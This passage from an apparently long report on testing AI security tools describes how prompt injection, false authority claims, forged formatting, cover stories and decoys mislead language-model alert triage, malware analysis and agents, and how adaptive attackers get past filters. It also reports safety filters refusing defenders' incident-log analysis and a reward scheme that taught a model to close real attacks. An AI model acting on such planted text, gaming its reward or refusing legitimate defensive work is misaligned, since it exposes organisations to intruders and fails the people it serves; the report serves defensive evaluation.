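| Gemini 4 as an agent with search tools | 9.3 | 9 |

The two Gemini models removed about 90% of the false positives, but they also removed between 31% and 44% of the real attacks that the detectors had found. At these rates, the company in the earlier base-rate example, whose detector flags 9.9 real attacks a day, would miss three or four of them. That example assumed the triage model would close only one real attack every other day, which seems too low given these results.

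The models missed attacks because they judged the relevant events harmless, not because they invented evidence. None of their answers cited an event that was missing from the alert, and on real attacks more than half of the cited events belonged to the attack. Removing background information reduced the share of all attacks still flagged after Flash-Lite's triage from 30% to 21%, with no change in false positives.

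Canale also tested letting the model act on its verdicts. Automatic containment was faster than human review of every alert but stopped about half as many attacks. It stopped 17, typically within 9 minutes, while human review stopped 32, typically within 29 minutes. Of the 16 automatic actions a day, two hit harmless activity.

### Training a model to close too much

An organisation might try to fix this by training a model on its own past alerts. Canale trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, this way and tested it on types of attack that the training had left out. After one pass through labelled examples, the model wrongly closed 36% of the alerts about these attacks. Canale then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and the share rose in all six runs, to between 43% and 86%. A second pass through the labelled examples worked better and cut the share to 13%.

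The reward scheme may explain the failure. The model earned 1 point for closing a false positive and lost 1 point for closing an attack. Sending an alert for review earned 0.5 points if it was an attack and nothing otherwise. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, the expected rewards are:

- closing: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p
- sending for review: 0.5p

Closing an alert has the higher expected reward whenever p, the probability that the alert is an attack, is below 0.4. A model trained this way should therefore learn to close an alert that has a 39% chance of being an attack, which no security team would want. Canale treats this as a hypothesis, because making the penalty for closing an attack five times larger gave mixed results. Either way, a vendor's statement that it trained a model on realistic alerts gives little assurance without results on attacks that were not in the training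 data.

### Classifiers and unfamiliar software

Malware classifiers have a comparable weakness, which Canale measured on real files. One of the classifiers, MalConv, is a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. On a test set built like its training data, it caught 99.92% of malware and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless files. Canale then retrained it without any harmless programs built with one common Microsoft toolchain (the software that turns source code into a finished program). At a standard threshold, the retrained MalConv flagged 0.09% of harmless files from familiar toolchains but 29.9% of those from the missing one.

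MalConv had given many of these harmless files such high scores that raising the threshold enough to hold the false-positive rate to 1% would have left it catching no malware. It had partly learned to recognize which tools built a program, much as the Android classifier described earlier had learned which app store an app came from. A second classifier, which used structural features chosen by experts, still caught 99.2% of the malware.

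The same thing happened on other systems. In one training set, most of the Mac malware but none of the harmless software was in a format that runs on two kinds of processor. When newer malware stopped using that format, a classifier that relied on file headers caught only half of it at a 1% false-positive rate.

Deliberate evasion hurt detection less in these tests than unfamiliar software did. Published methods that needed no knowledge of the model fooled MalConv at most 1% of the time, and an attacker who could inspect the model's internals succeeded with at most 16.8% of files. But in July 2019, researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber got most of their malware past a commercial antivirus product from Cylance, an early seller of machine-learning antivirus, by adding text copied from a harmless program. The added text did not change what the malware did. It worked because the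 product's model had learned to treat such text as strong evidence that a file was safe.

### Commands, false authority and forged structure

Attackers can manipulate language models in another way, because these models process the meaning of text as well as its statistical features. Pandey and Bhujang tested four kinds of injected text in security logs against GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They combined these with four levels of defence and three tasks: labelling each log entry, summarising it and recommending a response. Each of the 48 combinations had 120 malicious entries. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, first without any defence and then against the defence that worked best on average.

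| Injected text | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 0%, 0% | 7%, 0% | 9%, 1% |
| False claim of authority | 68%, 33% | 49%, 24% | 34%, 20% |
| Imitation of the system's own formatting | 17%, 16% | 96%, 38% | 39%, 10% |
| Command disguised as encoded text | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

Direct commands never changed a label, though they affected up to 15% of summaries under one of the intermediate defences. The disguised commands had no effect in any test. Any mistake that hid an attack would have counted as a success, even if the injected text didn't cause it, so these zero success rates suggest that GPT-4o-mini rarely missed these attacks on its own. The injected text therefore probably caused the failures that did occur. The simple attacks in the logs may also have been easier to recognise than Canale's, which spread their evidence across several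 systems.

Summaries were the weakest task, with attackers succeeding 96% of the time. The model almost never called an attack benign outright. Instead, it left the attack out, softened its description or concluded that nobody needed to act. A monitor that searched the summaries for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures, and an analyst who read only the summary might have missed them too.

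The defences helped unevenly. Telling the model that log fields were untrusted data, and marking where each field began and ended, cut the success rate of false-authority attacks on labels from 68% to 15%. Adding a fixed output format raised it to 33%, even though that combination had the best average across all tasks. A buyer who compares only averages could choose a worse defence for the task that matters most.

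Pandey and Bhujang also built a mock analyst, a program that imitates a language model's answers using success rates from earlier research. It costs nothing to run and always gives the same results, but it predicted the real model's behaviour poorly. It predicted that direct commands would succeed 92% of the time against an undefended labeller, but the actual rate was 0%. Across the three tasks, its average error ranged from 22 to 30 percentage points. The earlier research described models that still obeyed such commands, and the figures for GPT-4o-mini may likewise not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

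### Cover stories

A cover story is false but plausible content that makes suspicious evidence look harmless, and it contains no instruction for the model to refuse. Canale compared cover stories with direct commands on newer models. When Canale planted fixed commands in every field the attacker could write to, Flash-Lite closed one case because of them and kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none.

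Canale then used a second language model as an adaptive attacker. It wrote text for fields that a real intruder would control, saw only the triage model's verdict, and tried again after each failure. Flash-Lite closed 19 of 46 attacks without the attacker's text. The attacker got it to close 6 of the other 27 on the first attempt and 15 within eight attempts, bringing the total to 34. Gemini 4 was more robust. It closed 4 of 28 attacks without the attacker's text and another 4 after one attempt, but no more after three further attempts.

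The text that worked described the activity as routine or approved work, rather than addressing the model directly. The triage model was already instructed to treat every field as untrusted data, but a cover story is data too, and the model still has to weigh it. Probing was risky for the attacker, however, because more than 80% of the attempts led the triage model to classify the activity as malicious. A real intruder also would not normally see the verdicts.

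*ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested cover stories on language models that analyse suspected malware. The researchers added a passage to each file presenting it as part of a legitimate security product, without changing the program's own code. The models read a summary of each file's contents, including the text inside it, but never ran the files.

The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 50 malicious Windows programs, and it correctly identified 35 as malicious. After they added the cover story, it called 30 of those 35 benign. Direct commands in the same files changed none of the 35 verdicts to benign. In an earlier comparison on the same files, a bare claim of innocent purpose led to 14 benign verdicts, while a story that explained the suspicious features led to 29.

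Neither GPT-5.5 Pro nor Claude Opus 4.7 called any of the 35 files benign. GPT rated 25 of them below "malicious", usually as "suspicious", and Claude did so for 15. These counts probably overstate the effect, because Choi and colleagues measured downgrades from Gemini's original verdict rather than each model's own. For example, GPT rated nine files as suspicious both with and without the cover story. When a model kept the same verdict, its stated confidence tended to fall, by 0.07 for GPT and 0.02 for Claude on a scale from 0 to 1. Downgrades to "suspicious" can still help an attacker if analysts review the most severe verdicts first.

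The story also has to fit the malware. Gemini classified 16 of 40 malicious Linux files as benign, while GPT downgraded one and Claude downgraded three. Many of the 40 files resembled software that takes over internet-connected devices, and there is no reason for a security product to contain such software.

A more sceptical prompt helped but did not solve the problem. When Gemini was told that an attacker controlled the text inside a file, and to verify any claims in that text about the file, benign verdicts fell from 29 of the 35 files to 15 in a fresh comparison. Choi and colleagues recommend that other software should check such claims first, for example by verifying a program's digital signature, and pass the result to the model as an established fact, but they did not test this. They also did not run the altered programs to confirm that they still worked. They assumed so because they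 had not changed the executable parts.

The Skynet malware sample that Check Point reported in 2025 used a direct command, which is the weaker method. The command failed, but that is not evidence that the same AI analysers would have resisted a cover story.

### Decoys that waste an agent's time

False content can also send an agent looking in the wrong place. Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AgentLSD* using web-hacking puzzles, where the solver must exploit a flaw to obtain a secret string called a flag. They tested agents on a clean version of each puzzle and on versions with one added decoy, such as a link to a fake administrator page or a false error message. The flaw, the solution and the flag-checking software stayed the same, so a harder puzzle could not explain a drop in performance.

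Six models captured 41% of the flags in 11 puzzles without decoys. The researchers then tested three of the stronger models against 14 decoys and GPT-5 against the five most harmful ones. They reported results for the five most solvable puzzles. Gemma-4 31B lost almost none of its successes, but GPT-OSS 120B lost half to two thirds of its successes to the two most damaging kinds of decoy, which redirected the agent to a false goal or led it to explore.

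All the models needed more steps when they met decoys, typically about 20 more even when they still found the flag. In Gemma's worst case, a false error message added 39 steps to a puzzle that normally took it about ten.

Visiting a decoy did not necessarily lower an agent's success rate. DeepSeek-V4 Flash visited the decoy in 57% of its runs and solved the puzzle about as often in those runs as in the others. GPT-OSS solved 65% of the puzzles when it avoided the decoy and 28% when it visited it, and its visits tended to be much longer. Part of that gap may arise because an agent that is already struggling is more likely to try every link it sees.

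These agents were attacking websites and had up to 200 steps, whereas the defensive triage agents in ALERT-BENCH had between 3 and 15 searches per alert. Decoys only wasted effort in the puzzles, but if they added 20 steps to a defensive investigation, many agents would run out of searches before finding the attack. Nobody has yet confirmed this with a paired test of defenders. Golinelli and colleagues ran only five trials for each combination, did not test for statistical significance, and did not check how much of the extra effort came from there being more text on the page.

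### When the model refuses to help

A tool can also fail by refusing a task. In July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has since said that its own models drove the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models. This meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and refused much of the work.

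Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. This also kept the attackers' data, and the stolen credentials it referred to, inside the company. But an organisation without such a model ready would have to find and install one during an incident.

Refusals are easy to overlook in testing. A tester who removes dangerous commands from the sample logs, or uses mild examples, may never trigger the filter that blocks the tool during a real attack. Attackers can also cause refusals on purpose, which appears to be the aim of the decoy request that ESET found in a malicious script. Hugging Face's experience is a single case and gives no refusal rate, but it shows that the problem can affect a technically skilled company using some of the best models available.

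### Limiting what the model may close

No prompt has stopped these failures completely, so Canale also tested limits that the model cannot override. In the recommended system, alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more go straight to analysts, as do certain rare and severe signals. The remaining alerts go to the model, which can close one only if it classifies the activity as benign with a confidence of at least 0.9.

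Across three simulated two-day periods, the system's detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict, and the other 25 depended on it. Gemini 4 lost none of those 25 and cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. Canale then fixed the design and generated three new periods. In these, the model lost 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on it, and the complete system caught 57% of all attacks, down from 61%. By the formula for runs without a failure, the earlier result of zero losses in 25 cases was compatible with a true loss rate of up to 11%.

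Canale attributes the improvement mainly to the fixed policy, but the paper's comparisons suggest that better detection mattered more. In one simulated period, 37% of attacks were still flagged after Gemini 4 reviewed alerts from a simple detection stage, compared with 67% for the recommended stage, with the same number of false positives. Removing the limits on what the model could close would have lost only four more attacks over the three original periods. The recommended stage links people, devices and services, so one attack usually raises several alerts. Gemini 4 wrongly closed 109 alerts that contained attack events, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. This approach makes more work for analysts, who must open about four files for every attack the detectors find.

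The same redundancy helped against cover stories. The adaptive attacker had four rounds for each of seven attacks and hid none of the attacks from the analysts. It twice got the model to close the alert it targeted, but other alerts about the same intrusion remained open. With so few cases, however, the result is compatible with a success rate of up to 35%.

The confidence requirement works only if the model's stated confidence is informative. Canale's small trained model gave a confidence of exactly 0.9 for every answer, because all its training examples contained that number. When Canale replaced Gemini with the version trained for one pass, the requirement blocked nothing, and the model lost 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on the requirement.

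If an attack never raises an alert, no policy about closing alerts can recover it. Canale adjusted the detection rules knowing 16 of the 26 attack types and wrote the other ten afterwards. The complete system caught 88% of attacks of the 16 known types and 17% of attacks of the ten later ones. That gap is larger than any effect of the language model in the study, and the 17% figure is arguably more realistic for a new kind of attack.

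### Comparing the results

| Study | Model | Direct commands | Other false content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and Bhujang | GPT-4o-mini | No labels changed, up to 15% of summaries | Up to 68% of labels, up to 96% of summaries |
| Canale | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 case closed | 15 of 27 closed within eight attempts |
| Canale | Gemini 4 | None closed | 4 of 24 closed within four attempts |
| Choi and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | None of 35 called benign | 30 of 35 called benign |
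| Choi and colleagues | GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 | No comparable figure | None of 35 called benign, some downgraded |

The studies all found that direct commands rarely work, even though they used different models, tasks and scoring methods. A product test that relies mainly on such commands will therefore make almost any tool look safe. The studies also found that warning a model about untrusted text helps but leaves many failures. A warning removed about half of the benign verdicts in the malware study and about three quarters of the mislabelled logs in one part of the log study, and Canale's cover stories succeeded even with a warning in place.

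The size of the remaining problem depends on the model. The same cover story that fooled Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 times never got a benign verdict from two other leading models, and Gemini 4 resisted Canale's attacker much better than the cheaper Flash-Lite. A buyer therefore needs to know which model a product uses, and a vendor may weaken the product just by switching to a cheaper one. Stronger models do not remove the risk. Gemini 4 still failed against 12 of 39 attacks in the main triage experiment, even though that experiment had no adaptive attacker.

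None of the cover-story experiments tested a complete commercial product with its own filters and checks. The closest evidence is a side result from Choi and colleagues. After they added the cover story, Microsoft's Windows Defender missed 10 of the 39 malicious files it had originally caught. The cause was not the meaning of the text but the changes it made to the file features that Defender matches against known malware, much as in the Cylance case.

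A simulation also cannot show how a tool will perform when attacks are rare. Canale's company of 200 people suffers about 49 attacks a day in the two-day tests. If it suffered one a week and the false-positive rate stayed the same, the recommended system would produce about 70 false alerts for every attack it caught. The simulation also makes detection easier than it would be in practice, because every system keeps complete logs and records always show who owns each device unless an experiment removes them.

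Canale's detection methods did much worse on real logs. In 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include a red-team exercise, they detected the red team only once within a limit of 100 false positives a day, in an alert that covered 19 of the 169 malicious cases. On recordings from a single computer in a US defence research programme, one method found all three labelled attacks but raised 109 false positives a day. No method found any of them within a limit of ten false positives a day. These datasets lack the links between systems that the methods were designed to use, so the comparison is harsh, but many organisations have similar gaps in their logs.

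## How should an adversarial test be designed?

An adversarial test should measure how much harm a product prevents while someone is trying to get past it. The tester needs to compare results with the product on and off, because otherwise the product may get credit for stopping attacks that would have failed anyway. The attacker also needs to be able to react to what the product does, or the test may miss attacks that a persistent opponent would soon find.

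The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include security companies and test laboratories, has published a detailed test procedure. Its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) cover products marketed as protecting AI agents, such as an AI firewall for an email assistant. Triage models and malware classifiers fall outside the guidelines' scope, but most of the steps suit them too. Staff from vendors and laboratories contributed to the draft of 18 June. AMTSO (2026) held a public review until 20 July and planned to consider the comments before adoption, which AMTSO's *Documents* page dates to 2 September. The adopted text may therefore differ in places from the June draft.

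### Stating the claim and the attacker

A tester cannot check a claim such as "stops prompt injection", because it does not specify what counts as stopping, which attackers are covered or what side effects are acceptable. A testable claim might be that the product keeps an email assistant from sending customer data outside the company while blocking at most 1% of legitimate tasks. It would also define the attacker, for example as someone who can email the user, knows how the product works and gets ten attempts. AMTSO advises testers to fit the test to the claim. For example, a product that does not process images should not be marked down for missing instructions hidden in a picture.

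The test plan should describe the attacker just as precisely. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) distinguishes white-box attackers, who can inspect a model's internal numbers, from black-box attackers, who can only send inputs and read the outputs. Attackers also differ in whether they know the user's exact request to the agent or only the general kind of work.

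Researchers call very different attackers "adaptive". In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker gets six rounds and learns only how often each attempt succeeded. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the attacker knows the defence's decision rules and gets up to ten rounds of feedback, which can include the defence's own explanations. In *RATION* (2026), the attacker has a description of the defence, sees a record of each failed attempt and can use up to 200 runs per task. Surviving the *AutoDojo* attacker is therefore weak evidence that a defence would survive the *RATION* attacker.

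The number of attempts can affect a test's result more than anything else in its description. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a chatbot comply with a harmful request. The study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. However, the new method collected 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising, while the old method collected only one. If each response had a 1% chance of being harmful, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of 392 was harmful.

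Chouldechova and colleagues then sent plain harmful requests to an older Meta model 50 times each, at a high temperature. At least one response was harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 sophisticated methods in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge of success. Most of the apparent skill of the sophisticated methods may have come from repeated attempts.

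A tester also cannot calculate the success rate over many attempts from the success rate of a single attempt. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 during coding work. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the figure for a hundred would have been 99%. Some scenarios were evidently much harder than others, so a tester who wants the success rate for a hundred attempts has to make all hundred.

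### Checking each attack with the product off

An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the product. The server meant to receive the stolen data may be down, or an update may have made the model refuse. AMTSO's draft therefore normally treats a scenario as valid only if the harm can occur in the same environment with the product absent, disabled or set not to intervene. Testers can repeat this check after the main run in case something has changed.

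Dead attacks, which cannot harm anyone, can distort a result in either direction. A tester who counts harm will record each one as a success for the product, while a tester who counts alerts will record a failure whenever the product ignores one.

*CyberPersistBench* (2026) shows how much it matters to compare results with and without security controls. AI agents tried to keep a foothold on computers in 128 tasks, first with the system's built-in controls off and then with them on. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol succeeded on 52 tasks with the controls off and 17 with them on, so the controls accounted for a reduction of 35. Counting all 111 failures with the controls on as stopped attacks would overstate the controls' effect, because the agent failed 76 tasks even with them off.

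The equivalent check for a triage model is to confirm that it catches the attack when nobody is trying to mislead it. A tester comparing several models should measure each against its own starting verdicts. In their malware study, Choi and colleagues did this only for Gemini.

### Running attacks and legitimate work

A product that blocks everything will prevent every attack, so a test has to include legitimate tasks as well. ProtectAI, one of the filters that Ma and colleagues tested, cut the success rate of a standard attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent from 51% to 8% in a set of simulated coding, shopping and everyday tasks. But with the filter on, the agent could complete only one of 60 legitimate tasks, down from 28.

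AMTSO recommends that tests include legitimate work that resembles an attack, such as an authorised bulk export of data or a developer's search for exposed passwords. Testers should report false positives separately from the attack results, because a combined score could hide a poor result on either. They should also separate automatic blocks from requests for the user's approval, because an approval request protects only users who can tell a bad action from a good one.

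Some products behave differently under attack. *APEX* (2026) found that StackOne, a rival product, rejected more of the agent's actions under adaptive attacks. Fewer attacks succeeded, but the agent also finished less of its ordinary work. A tester who measured ordinary work only in the absence of attacks would have missed that drop.

Between runs, the tester normally resets the agent's conversation and memory, its files and databases, and the external services it uses, so that an attack from one run doesn't affect the next. However, some attacks unfold over time. For example, a tool might behave well when the agent first connects to it and turn malicious a week later. The product may need its record of the earlier behaviour to detect the change, in which case erasing that record would prevent detection. AMTSO accepts either resetting or keeping this information between runs, as long as the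 tester reports which they did.

Every scenario also needs repeated runs because of the randomness and confidence limits explained earlier. Hofer and colleagues tested 80 pairs, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal. For each pair, they ran four independent searches for an attack and tried each resulting attack six times. Two versions of their attack had almost the same average success rate against GPT-5, 4.5% and 4.7%. But the version tailored to each task succeeded at least once on about 14% of the pairs, while the general-purpose version did so on 30%. Reporting only the average would have hidden that the general-purpose attack threatened about twice as many pairs.

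### Scoring the outcomes

An agent, the model inside it and the security product can each affect the outcome, so "blocked" and "not blocked" are too few categories. AMTSO's draft has six. The table's last column shows how they apply to an invented test with 100 scenarios. Twenty of the scenarios cause no harm even with the product off, and the column shows what happens in the other 80 with the product on.

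| Outcome | What happened | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented | The product stopped the harm, at any stage | 35 |
| Detected but not prevented | The product noticed the attack, but the harm still occurred | 8 |
| Model refusal | The model declined without any help from the product | 25 |
| Model recognition | The model remarked on something suspicious, but nothing stopped the harm | 0 |
| Missed | The harm occurred and the product did nothing relevant | 12 |
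| Inconclusive | The tester cannot tell what happened | 0 |

The same results can support three different claims about protection:

- 80%, because no harm occurred in 80 of the 100 scenarios (20 that never worked, 25 refusals and 35 preventions)
- 44%, because the product prevented harm in 35 of the 80 valid scenarios
- 64%, because the product prevented harm in 35 of the 55 scenarios in which the model did not refuse

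The first claim is misleading because the product was responsible for fewer than half of the 80 good results. AMTSO's draft rules out that claim but does not prescribe a formula, so a tester could follow the draft and publish either of the other two. A vendor could also advertise 78% "detection" by including the eight attacks that the product detected too late and dividing the total by 55.

The test gives the product no credit for the model's refusals, because the customer may already have that model or may later replace it. Ma and colleagues found that, with Meta's PromptGuard filter in place, the standard attack never succeeded against an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 but succeeded 54% of the time against one running GPT-4o-mini. Without it, the rates were 0.3% and 59%, so the filter made little difference in either case.

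A refusal still protects the user. Someone buying an agent and a security product together may care most that 20 of the 80 valid attacks caused harm, regardless of which component stopped the rest. AMTSO therefore wants testers to report refusals, but separately.

In the example, the model refused 25 attacks even though all 80 had worked with the product off. Either the model was inconsistent, or the product caused the refusals by changing what the model saw, in which case AMTSO's draft allows credit for them. Running the 80 scenarios again with the product off would help to settle it. If 55 attacks succeeded this time, the product would have reduced the number from 55 to 20, a cut of 64%. If all 80 succeeded, the cut would be from 80 to 20, or 75%, and the product would deserve credit for the refusals too.

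This second comparison also avoids a bias between types of product. Suppose a rival product screens text before the model reads it. It removes 55 of the 80 attacks, including 20 that the model would have refused anyway. The model refuses five of the remaining 25, and the other 20 succeed. Twenty attacks succeed with either product, but the rival is credited with blocking 69% of valid scenarios and the original with 44%. Leaving out the attacks that the model refused narrows the gap to 73% against 64%. Comparing harm with each product on and off gives both the same result.

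AMTSO prefers to decide which category applies using evidence the tester can observe rather than the vendor's statements. If the attacker's goal is to steal data, the tester can run the receiving server and see whether the data arrives. An alert raised after the data arrives counts as detection, not prevention. A product that misses the injected text but blocks the outgoing message deserves full credit, because the user was just as safe.

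The published report should name the versions and settings of the product, the agent and the model, and explain where the scenarios came from. If vendors supplied some of them, no vendor should have contributed a disproportionate share. AMTSO also asks for results by category, any departures from the published method, and how the test environment differed from real use. For an adaptive test, the report should also give the attacker's model, feedback and number of attempts.

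### Why fixed attacks overstate protection

Many tests of agent defences use a fixed list of attacks, often written before the defence existed. Developers can study the list, and even if they do not, the attacks stay the same after the defence blocks them. A filter may score well only because it recognises the style of the examples.

Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to measure the difference. It extends AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which an agent uses simulated banking, messaging and travel services to do tasks such as paying bills. The attacker controls some of the text the agent reads and tries to make the agent do something else, such as pay the wrong person. Software then checks whether the payment went through, which avoids the errors language models make when they judge success.

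Ma and colleagues used a separate language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the attacker. It received a ranked list of earlier attempts with the number of times each had succeeded, proposed reasons for the results and wrote a new attempt. It was told the general types of defence but not which one it faced. After six rounds, they measured the best new attempt. They tested ten defences on agents running five models and compared the results with those of a standard attack from AgentDojo. The table shows eight set-ups with GPT-4o-mini, each tested on 389 attack cases and 57 ordinary tasks.

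| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | Removes sentences that look like injections | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | Removes sentences that look like injections | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | Uses a language model to remove injected instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
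| DRIFT | Plans the agent's actions, then checks departures with a language model | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | Limits which tools the agent may use, and how | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | Blocks sensitive actions based on values from untrusted text | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | Plans from the user's request alone and tracks where values came from | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

The fixed attack never got past PIGuard, but more than a quarter of the adaptive attacks did. In one case that Ma and colleagues traced, the filter missed the successful text because it looked like part of an ordinary document and contained no sentence that read as an instruction. Cover stories exploit much the same weakness in triage models.

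The adaptive attack was sometimes less successful than the fixed one, as in the first row. To isolate the effect of adaptation, Ma and colleagues required the attacker to produce new text even when one of its starting texts worked better. A real attacker would use whatever worked, so a tester who wants to estimate the risk should take the more successful of the two attacks for each target.

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks also depends on the model. With PIGuard in place, the adaptive attack succeeded in 10.5% of cases against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 5.1% against GPT-5.4-mini and 0.8% against Claude Haiku 4.5. The fixed attack never succeeded against these three models. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so its 28% is a poor guide for customers using current models. However, switching from the fixed to the adaptive attack still raised the success rate from zero to 8.2% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro,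 a much stronger model.

Attack success also depends on how much of the action the user specifies. Some requests specify all of it, while others, such as "do everything on my to-do list", leave it to a document. With PIGuard and GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17% of cases where the request was fully specified and 54% of cases where the document determined the action. The second figure is rough because only 24 of the 389 cases were of that type. If the benchmark had contained equal numbers of its three types of request, the overall rate would have been 34% instead of 28%. A company whose staff often leave the action to a document should expect a higher rate than the benchmark's overall figure.

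Ma and colleagues ran each evaluation once, so small differences in the table mean little. The larger gaps are consistent with other studies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences that stopped most fixed attacks, including PIGuard, let through up to 50% of adaptive ones on a small model. In a study of jailbreaks, *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a guard that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks failed in about one episode in three once the attacker adapted. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) showed that attackers who knew how a defence worked could break most of a dozen published defences that had looked strong.

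### Defences that limit what an agent can do

Adaptation helped the attacker much less against Progent, ROPE and CaMeL. These defences restrict the agent's actions instead of trying to recognise malicious text, so rewording an attack does not help if the agent still lacks permission to carry it out. Narisetty and colleagues call such defences out-of-band because the rules operate outside the language model.

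Progent was tested on an agent running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with eight user tasks in each of three simulated settings. The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defence and 4.2% with Progent, averaged over three runs. A second attack targeted the language model that Progent uses to update its rules. The attack text presented the attacker's goal as a harmless step that the user had already approved, to try to get the model to permit it. This attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time, possibly because the milder wording was also less persuasive to the agent.

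The result is encouraging, but the attack was a single handwritten template that did not change in response to failures. It took account of the defence but was not fully adaptive. The researchers also work for LaunchSafe, which bases its products on the same approach. However, Ma and colleagues' attacker did adapt, and it succeeded against Progent in AgentDojo at most 7.7% of the time with any of the five models.

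The study also shows why the check with the product off matters. In one of the three settings, office work, no attack succeeded even without a defence. AMTSO's rule would normally exclude those attacks. Excluding them raises the average success rates to 38.7% without a defence, 6.4% with Progent and 4.0% for the special attack. Progent still cuts the success rate about sixfold, but the remaining rate is 50% higher than the published average.

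Limiting an agent's actions can also stop it from doing its job. In the study by Narisetty and colleagues, Progent reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%. Ma and colleagues found that on AgentDojo, Progent reduced the share of ordinary tasks GPT-4o-mini completed only slightly, from 67% to 63%. On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended work, the share fell from 47% to 7%. A buyer who saw only the AgentDojo results would have thought that Progent barely affected the agent's work.

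### Are adaptive tests worth the cost?

The time adaptive testing takes could be a concern for a laboratory that compares ten products every few months. Hofer and colleagues' black-box search took about 0.6 hours for each attempt to find an attack, or about 190 hours to test one agent on 80 pairs with four searches per pair. A white-box method took 1.5 hours per search, or 480 hours in total, and was about half as successful.

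But they also found that it took less work to develop one attack text on 18 training cases and use it for every task than to tailor an attack to each. Four searches took about ten hours in total, and the resulting attacks succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B, compared with 44.6% for the tailored ones. AutoDojo needs only six rounds per target, and doubling that number raised its success rate against PIGuard from 28.0% to 30.8%. Some adaptation is therefore practical, although the work still multiplies with every product, model and retest.

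A more serious objection is that adaptive results are hard to compare, because the score depends on the attacker as well as the product. When Hofer and colleagues used the weaker GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5 to write the general-purpose attacks, the success rate against Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2% to 10.7%. This was partly because attacking models sometimes refuse to write attacks. In one experiment with GPT-5-mini, 37% of searches ended with no attack text until the researchers changed the model's instructions. A tester who overlooked these refusals would have overestimated the product's resistance to attack.

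Using the same attacks on every product does not solve the problem. Attacks that Hofer and colleagues developed against Qwen3-4B with the white-box method succeeded less than 2% of the time against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *RATION* tuned its attacks to its own defence and acknowledges that competing defences may therefore look safer than they are. *APEX* left one adaptive attack out of its results because that attack was barely more successful than the fixed ones. This was reasonable, since surviving a weak attack proves little, but it shows that a test described as "adaptive" in a report is not necessarily demanding.

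A laboratory can make the comparison fairer by giving every product the same attacking model, starting texts, feedback and number of attempts, and letting the attacker adapt to each product separately. It can also include a defence that others have already broken, such as PIGuard. If the attacker cannot break that defence, its failure against a new product is weak evidence that the product is secure. Publishing the attacker's success rate after one, ten and a hundred attempts would show whether a product stops attackers or only slows them down.

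Fixed and held-out test sets are still needed alongside a well-controlled adaptive test, because each measures something different. A fixed set is easy to run and repeat, so it can show whether an update has broken something that used to work. A held-out set, which neither the vendor nor the attacking model has seen, shows whether a good result extends beyond familiar cases. Canale's complete system, for example, did far worse on types of attack that were not used in its development. An adaptive test estimates how much effort it would take to defeat the product on purpose.

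A company could run the fixed set after every update, use the held-out set to choose between products, and pay for an adaptive test before letting an agent handle money or customer data. The held-out set is the hardest to maintain. AMTSO wants testers to keep the raw attack texts and logs so that vendors can review and dispute the results. Once a vendor has seen the cases, the laboratory needs new ones for the next round.

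## Do automated testing tools report correctly?

Automated testing tools make errors, sometimes large enough to make a secure product look weak. In one check of Garak, Nvidia's scanner for language models, its built-in judges disagreed with an AI referee on 28% of replies. AI penetration testers can find a weakness in one run and miss it in the next, and some report weaknesses that no attacker could use. Human-checked samples, repeated runs and working demonstrations of each weakness all reduce these errors, but none eliminates them.

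### How a scanner calculates a success rate

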